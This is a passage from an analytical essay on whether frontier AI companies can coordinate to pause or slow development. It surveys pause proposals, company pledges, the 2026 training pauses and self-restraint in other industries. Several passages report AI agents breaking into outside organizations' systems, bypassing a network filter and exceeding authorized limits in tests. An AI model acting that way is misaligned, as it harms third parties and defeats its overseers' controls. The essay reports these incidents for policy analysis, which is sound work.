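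Anthropic has made a loose, conditional offer to slow down. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company's in-house institute said it expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic's offer specifies none of these, so no rival could bring it into force by signing something. Anthropic could also continue if any company near the frontier refused, including one abroad.

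Employees could make such a promise without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a pledge to stop working on AI advancement for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab have signed. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A survey would first establish whether employees would accept any version of the pledge.

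This design gets around a chief executive who refuses, but a lab with fewer than N willing employees can still block everyone else. According to the proposal, the survey would be useful even if the pledge never takes effect, because it would show what holds researchers back. Many employees have already signed the petition asking the government to help with pacing, but signing is much easier than giving up months of work.

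### One failed test, several pauses

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers pause only when there is evidence of danger. Developers, or auditors acting for them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models. All of them also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. The failed model's developer investigates the problem and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet a safety standard.

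Without coordinated pausing, a developer that finds a danger and stops falls behind its competitors, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Coordinated pausing spreads that loss among the companies. It also gives each company an interest in its rivals' safety, because a failure at any of them interrupts its own work. *Response to Coordinated pausing* objects that developers afraid of falling behind need a clearer account of why the loss is worth accepting. Sharing the loss only partly answers this objection, because a company whose own models have passed every test would still have to stop.

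Alaga and Schuett describe three ways companies could coordinate a pause without a new law. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it reports that any company's model has failed a test. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would apply the same tests to everyone and could check compliance. In a fourth version, the law would require the tests and the pauses.

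None of the three private versions can bind a company that refuses to join. Alaga and Schuett expect such a company to face public pressure once people know others have paused, but they advise members against retaliating, since that could breach antitrust law. They also concede that a single developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm. Cloud providers could help by cutting off computing power during a pause, though this wouldn't stop a company with its own data centers. Even a member may decide to pay the contractual penalty and carry on, so the penalty would have to be large, perhaps tied to revenue.

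Companies could also abuse the trigger. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up, while the leader might report a false danger to slow the companies behind it. Alaga and Schuett propose open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers. It may be more likely, however, that nobody reports a real danger. Before the July break-in, a scheme like this would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had treated the early warning signs as a failed test and told the other companies.

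### Pulling rivals along by example

Amodei believes that a careful company can influence its rivals without any agreement. He calls this the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says it means showing that a responsible practice is workable and letting market pressure spread it, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own account of what he has seen, and he names no particular practice or company, but Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits the pattern.

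Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic's lead induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, the safety gains don't justify the faster race. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep much of its influence from second place and do less to speed up the race.

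Mowshowitz's smaller doubt is that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so the companies they reject may overestimate how much a practice matters to job seekers. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

The argument is most convincing for practices that a rival can copy without falling behind, such as publishing a risk report or giving an evaluator access. But a company that copies a slower pace gives up part of what it is competing for. Anthropic's institute seems to accept this in the essay Felstead quotes, which says that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

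Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard suggests that rivals might respond little if one lab slowed down. If one of his three labs cuts capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 10, the others cut theirs only to 46. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 68, whereas the same cut at all three labs would lower it to 52. Even if the first lab almost stops its capability research, the industry gets only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would achieve. Rivals may not respond to a small cut at all, and if the prize for leading is smaller than Gan assumes, they speed up slightly.

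These results don't refute Amodei, because the model leaves out recruits, customers and journalists, who might reward the slower lab. They do show how large those rewards would have to be to make slowing down worthwhile. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to a common speed would collapse, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in his model chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't punish a cheat by returning to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of that punishment can sustain pacing, provided companies discover the cheating in time.

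## How have the companies' promises to hold back fared?

In 2018, before it had a product to sell, OpenAI published a charter that commits it to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

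This promise would settle the two-firm dilemma, since one firm would leave the race. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close it is, and it has never announced that one qualified. By November 2026 it was backing a competitive field with common standards over a race with a single winner, according to a blog post covered in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should commit to the same. OpenAI would again judge its own compliance.

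### Pledges and their exits

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed to it. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the letter had changed the company's plans.

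In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, protect the trained parameters (the weights) from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. None of these promises limited how fast the companies could develop AI. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked all sixteen whether they would keep their promises, and only some said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

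*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the grades may understate what the companies did.

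Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement gives them a way to share the kind of warning that coordinated pausing depends on, but it does not oblige them to pause when they receive one. Members can also warn each other only of dangers they have recognized. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did not grasp the significance of its own early warning signs until an audit in July 2026.

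At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies came closest to a joint promise to stop. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, including xAI and China's Zhipu, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 with thresholds beyond which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model it couldn't keep below them. In 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, could list only twelve of the twenty signatories as having published policies. Each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had reached them.

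Several companies also wrote exceptions into these frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a similar clause, under which it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said its recommended safeguards would benefit society only if all the relevant companies provided similar protection.

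Such clauses are reasonable because a company that holds back alone is still exposed to its rivals' accidents. But if every company has one, a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises. A company also has a commercial reason to conclude that a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and it usually can't inspect those safeguards.

Anthropic's other promises weakened too. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time its models reached Level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections without having fully defined Level 4, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 document outdated. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for Level 4, though the original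 promise had also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations".

The same policy had committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei writes in the November essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise depends on the company's own judgment.

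### What stopped in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Anthropic published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, as The Next Web recounts. OpenAI had argued that week that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both companies stopped some of their work that summer after their models broke into other organizations' systems.

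| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Trigger | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic also paused some training |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Its models' unauthorized actions in tests | OpenAI also paused some training |
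| Meta, by mid-September | Launch of a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security concerns | No matching delay reported |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date reported | Agents getting past network limits | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Researchers' safety concerns | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
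| Google, from 30 September | Wide access to Gemini 4 Argon | At least until late October | Evaluation before release | No matching delay reported |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of some models, full internal use of one | Not stated | Models below its standards; unfinished testing | No matching delay reported |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | None; a precaution | No matching delay reported |

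OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August dates. The runs OpenAI paused were preparing models for deployment through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic paused some training after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) described the pause as lasting several weeks. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that, of the two companies, "neither is stopping".

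Accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

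OpenAI's rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, at first with restricted access. A month later Argon was still under evaluation, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer. The launches show that neither company held back a finished product because a competitor had stopped. They don't show that either sped up to exploit the pause, since both had presumably trained these models before it began.

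Disclosure influenced rivals more than pausing did. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Those findings led it to pause training. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

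Most of these pauses are weak evidence that a company will slow down for safety's sake. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's servers faces lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reason to stop and fix the fault whatever it thinks about the pace of AI. Anthropic's November delay is different, at least by its own account, because Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it.

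### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. The group now being moved is about 2 percent of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but it comes from the teams that build the models. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal.

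Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At the average rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, too little for an outsider to distinguish from measurement error. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. Their discoveries could make the eventual training run faster or better, so a late start may not delay the finish by as much.

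Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for claims of control: a named person who decides, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Anthropic has given a date and a length, and it has postponed something. But it has not published a standard that would let an outsider judge in January whether the work was finished. Anthropic wants to start training and will itself decide whether it is ready.

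The pause on releases is harder to interpret, because customers kept getting better models while Anthropic held back others they had never seen. Anthropic said it had postponed the general release of some advanced models because they fell short of its standards for more capable systems. On 9 November, three weeks before the essay, it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding and reasoning. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both the pause and the continuing updates.

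Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He argues that even the shorter wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

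The effect of these waiting periods depends on how often new models arrive. If a new generation takes six months, 14 days is about 8 percent of the cycle, while 60 to 90 days is between a third and a half. If AI shortens the cycle to two months, 14 days becomes 23 percent, and 90 days is longer than the whole cycle. A fixed waiting period therefore restrains fast development more than slow development, which is its purpose. But the older models keep doing research during the wait, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided, though that may be considerable. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Until that outside estimate, the evidence for such an acceleration had come mostly from the companies' own statements.

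### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors should oversee the whole arrangement.

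The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this "self-policing" with a June presidential order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Trump has since created an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October.

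The signatories had no deadlines for two months, until they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Anthropic is ahead of this schedule in one respect, since it agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

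A company could meet all these deadlines and still develop AI faster than before, because the accord doesn't limit training, computing power or the use of AI to build AI. If the signatories keep it, that will be some evidence that rivals can honor a common standard for inspection, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down. It won't show whether they would keep an agreement to slow down, because they haven't made one. Each delay in the table was one company's decision, made without any promise from a rival. Other companies didn't follow, as the two-firm example predicts when one company slows down alone. That doesn't show how the same companies would behave if each could count on the others to slow down too.

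### What holding back costs

Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October. In it, the company warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also disclosed that more than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. An earlier draft had called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to remain competitive, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported.

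Most of Anthropic's customers move to its newest model when one appears and would otherwise keep using the old one, so the 80 percent figure doesn't mean that a six-month pause would cost the company four-fifths of its revenue. Customers would leave only if a competitor offered something better in the meantime, which makes the cost of pausing depend heavily on what rivals do. If all the companies paused together, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and much of the loss would disappear.

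Open-weight models would still put pressure on such a group. They trail closed models by about four months, and a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead if it also pushed back release. Yeni Şafak reports that China's Moonshot sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of all text traffic in August, up from 13 percent in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

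Computing contracts raise the stakes further, because a company must pay for much of the capacity whether it uses it or not. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary with what they include. Yeni Şafak counts at least $417 billion agreed since late 2025 for renting chips and servers. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) puts the possible total at $807 billion. Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. A revised prospectus gave about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about thirteen years of sales at the third quarter's revenue of nearly $17 billion.

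Anthropic can afford a short delay despite these bills. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised $81 billion from its share sale. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments. The founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot force them to hurry. But the company can't afford a lasting loss of customers to a faster rival, since its commitments assume years of rapid growth. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did, and that its core business plan relies on recursive self-improvement.

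Spending on safety has been similarly cautious. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. That is close to the 5 percent Gan assumes for racing labs, though his figure is a share of all of a lab's computing power. Amodei writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figures in his essay.

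Anthropic's shares rose on the day the November delay was announced. They opened about 7 percent higher, were up 8.37 percent at one point, according to The National, and later stood about 10 percent up at $101.10. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83.

The rise doesn't show that the market rewards restraint. AI shares had been swinging widely, and the same essay called for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors too. Rumors had also spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed them, but investors might have taken them as a sign of technical strength. The delay may also have been old news, since The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported in October that the company had delayed training a powerful new model, possibly the same one, over security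 concerns. The rise is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will abandon a developer as soon as it slows down, though six weeks is too short to test their patience much.

### Pressure from the staff

Employees can make it harder for AI companies to move fast. Their petition to the US government, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, was circulating by 1 September, before Amodei published his essay with nearly the same title. The signers did not threaten to stop work if their employers carried on, so Amodei could sign it alongside his own staff.

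In September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic and had earlier been at OpenAI, quit his job, saying the labs were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's efforts to find flaws in its own alignment work, stayed, though he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both men as evidence that the alarm comes from people doing the work.

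On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Amodei's Race to the Top relies on such people preferring Anthropic to its rivals, so losing their good opinion could hurt its recruiting as well as its reputation.

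The clearest case of staff affecting a release is at OpenAI, where researchers voiced safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests. The company shelved the launch planned for October. The researchers had test results that nobody outside the company could see, and the decision concerned a single model. A researcher who objects to the pace of the whole field has less leverage, because leaving one frontier developer usually means joining another that is also racing, or giving up the work.

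## When have other industries and professions restrained themselves?

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* asking their whole field to put off some of its most promising experiments. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms and growing them in bacteria. The biologists feared that someone might create a microbe that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from a tumor virus, and that it might escape. Nobody inspected laboratories and the letter set no penalty, but scientists everywhere complied, according to a later account by Paul Berg of Stanford, who organized the letter.

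Other groups have tried to restrain themselves with less success, or have succeeded only when a regulator backed them. Success seems to depend largely on how many parties must hold back, how much they lose by doing so, how easily others can detect cheating, what penalties cheaters face, and whether a government is ready to step in.

### Two pauses by biologists

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American work, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

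Waiting delayed part of the biologists' research by a few months. The rules were harder to uphold once labs were competing for a major result. *Science* reported in 1977 that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, had used a DNA carrier before NIH certified it.

The second pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. In late 2011, the public learned that two teams, one in Rotterdam and one led from Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked journals to withhold the details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause in such work. They extended it until January 2013, when they said research could resume in countries that had settled their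 safety rules.

This pause also held, as far as anyone knows, but the two teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and journals published both papers while it was in force. The pause didn't settle whether anyone should do this research. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and kept that policy until December 2017.

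In both cases only a few laboratories had to stop, and they depended on public funders who could have imposed their own rules. Secret work also had little value to the scientists, because they earned credit by publishing.

### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 turned the public against every company that ran a reactor. A second serious accident at any plant could have ended the business for all of them. That year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of how INPO worked, is named for the operators' dependence on one another's safety.

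In Rees's account, much of INPO's force came from embarrassment. Its inspectors rated every plant but kept the ratings from the public. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a closed room and showed them one another's ratings by name. Executives with low ratings then had to face peers whose companies were endangered by their plants.

Insurance added financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it pushed the operators to create INPO without any legislation. Membership was voluntary, but he adds that a plant outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

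The third source of pressure was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, quotes Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It also notes that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

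The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the NRC found operators asleep on duty, suggests how much the regulator mattered. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, according to the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). INPO's history of the trouble, set out in a letter to the company, begins with its evaluation of the plant in December 1984, more than two years before the shutdown. After the shutdown, INPO took its criticism to members of the company's board, and a new chief executive took over in 1988. Peer pressure may have helped to remove the management, but it hadn't fixed the plant before the NRC shut it down.

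Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine, because the NRC also tightened its rules after that accident and operators gained experience.

The industry was also unusually well suited to policing itself. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* described how INPO's inspectors visited 66 sites run by 26 utilities every two years, for five to six weeks at a time. The journal found the idea intriguing but said it would not transfer easily, because oil companies are more numerous, move their operations around, use more varied technology, and have trade secrets to protect and antitrust law to worry about. Utilities with regulated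 prices and local customers could share what they knew about safety without helping a competitor.

### Responsible Care, with and without inspectors

Chemical companies also feared one another's accidents. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, made a program called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The program contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how far a company must cut pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program's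 codes, but it had expelled nobody for this when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox (2000) examined whether a program like Responsible Care could work without penalties. They studied 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, and by 1996, 160 did. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

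The researchers took each facility's emissions from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which US manufacturers must report, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each facility as dirty or clean depending on whether it emitted more or less than that. This kept them from blaming companies just for being big or for making products that are hard to make cleanly. They combined these scores for each company and compared how fast members and non-members improved, allowing for size, public visibility and how dirty each company was at the start.

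Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members in the same branch of the industry, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, companies outside the program improved faster than they had before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

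King and Lenox found no sign that the program made its members cleaner, but their finding that members did worse is less secure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, though that test has little power here because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured only pollution, not accidents or the other matters that the codes covered.

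King and Lenox explain the result by opportunism. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, so a careless company could benefit from the program's reputation without paying for improvements. They also point out that members were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. They propose that penalties come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have nothing to gain or lose from the judgment.

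The industry later moved some way in this direction. In its reply to the study, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had modernized the program and added mandatory security rules with third-party verification. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later took the view that effective programs draw on the power of outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check on members.

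### Did DuPont hold back, or cash in?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams, aerosol sprays and solvents. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Like the AI companies' promises to stop if they judge a danger too great, DuPont's promise left the company to decide when the condition was met.

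In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the late 1990s. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported ozone losses of 1.7 to 3 percent over the Northern Hemisphere. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phase-out in 1990, and the protocol has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

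Skeptics say the treaty succeeded because DuPont already had something better to sell. Dialogue Earth notes that the company identified HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont might have welcomed regulation. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, which left producers with too many factories and poor profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. Customers would tolerate the price, since the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not switch while the old gas was still on sale, so only governments could create the new market.

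Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argues that substitutes were not ready. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont reported in 1979 that alternatives were possible but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation faded around 1980, DuPont and the other producers dropped their research within a year. In 1986, with regulation back on the agenda, DuPont told officials the same thing, because it had done no further work. American producers accepted something like a freeze but protested loudly against a 50 percent cut. The technical breakthroughs began in early 1988.

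Patent data support Parson's account of the timing. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) compares patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes with patents on industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500 percent. A second method, which combines several comparison chemicals to match the substitutes more closely, gave smaller rises of 135 and 180 percent. The number of patents climbed gradually, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have filed a burst of patents as soon as governments signed.

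This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it doesn't refute Maxwell and Briscoe, who say DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes by 1986. A company can expect to profit from a product it hasn't yet developed. Their main disagreement with Parson is over motive. He says DuPont supported mild controls because of the science, and that its support had nothing to do with substitutes. Motive is hard to establish from outside, and DuPont could also tell from the scientific findings that stricter rules were coming.

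In both accounts, DuPont would not have switched without regulation. The strongest evidence is that the company started and stopped its research as the threat of a law came and went. It also profited less than it had hoped. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water instead of waiting for DuPont's new solvents, and Congress taxed the windfall from CFCs and set an end date for some of the substitutes.

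Dugoua argues, more hopefully, that a modest binding limit gives companies a reason to innovate, innovation makes the next cut cheaper, and governments can then agree to a stricter limit. Treaties could then achieve more than economic theory implies. The theory predicts that countries sign environmental treaties only when compliance costs them little, which would make the treaties nearly pointless. The protocol was binding because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer could not escape the limit by moving to one.

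### Where frontier AI differs

| Case | Parties | Cost of restraint | Detecting cheating | Penalties | Government threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | One small research field | Months of delay | No inspection, but secret results earned no credit | Disapproval; later, loss of grants | Funders could write rules |
| H5N1 | 39 signatories | A year's delay, after the main results | Few suitable laboratories | Disapproval, possible loss of grants | Officials were already reviewing the work |
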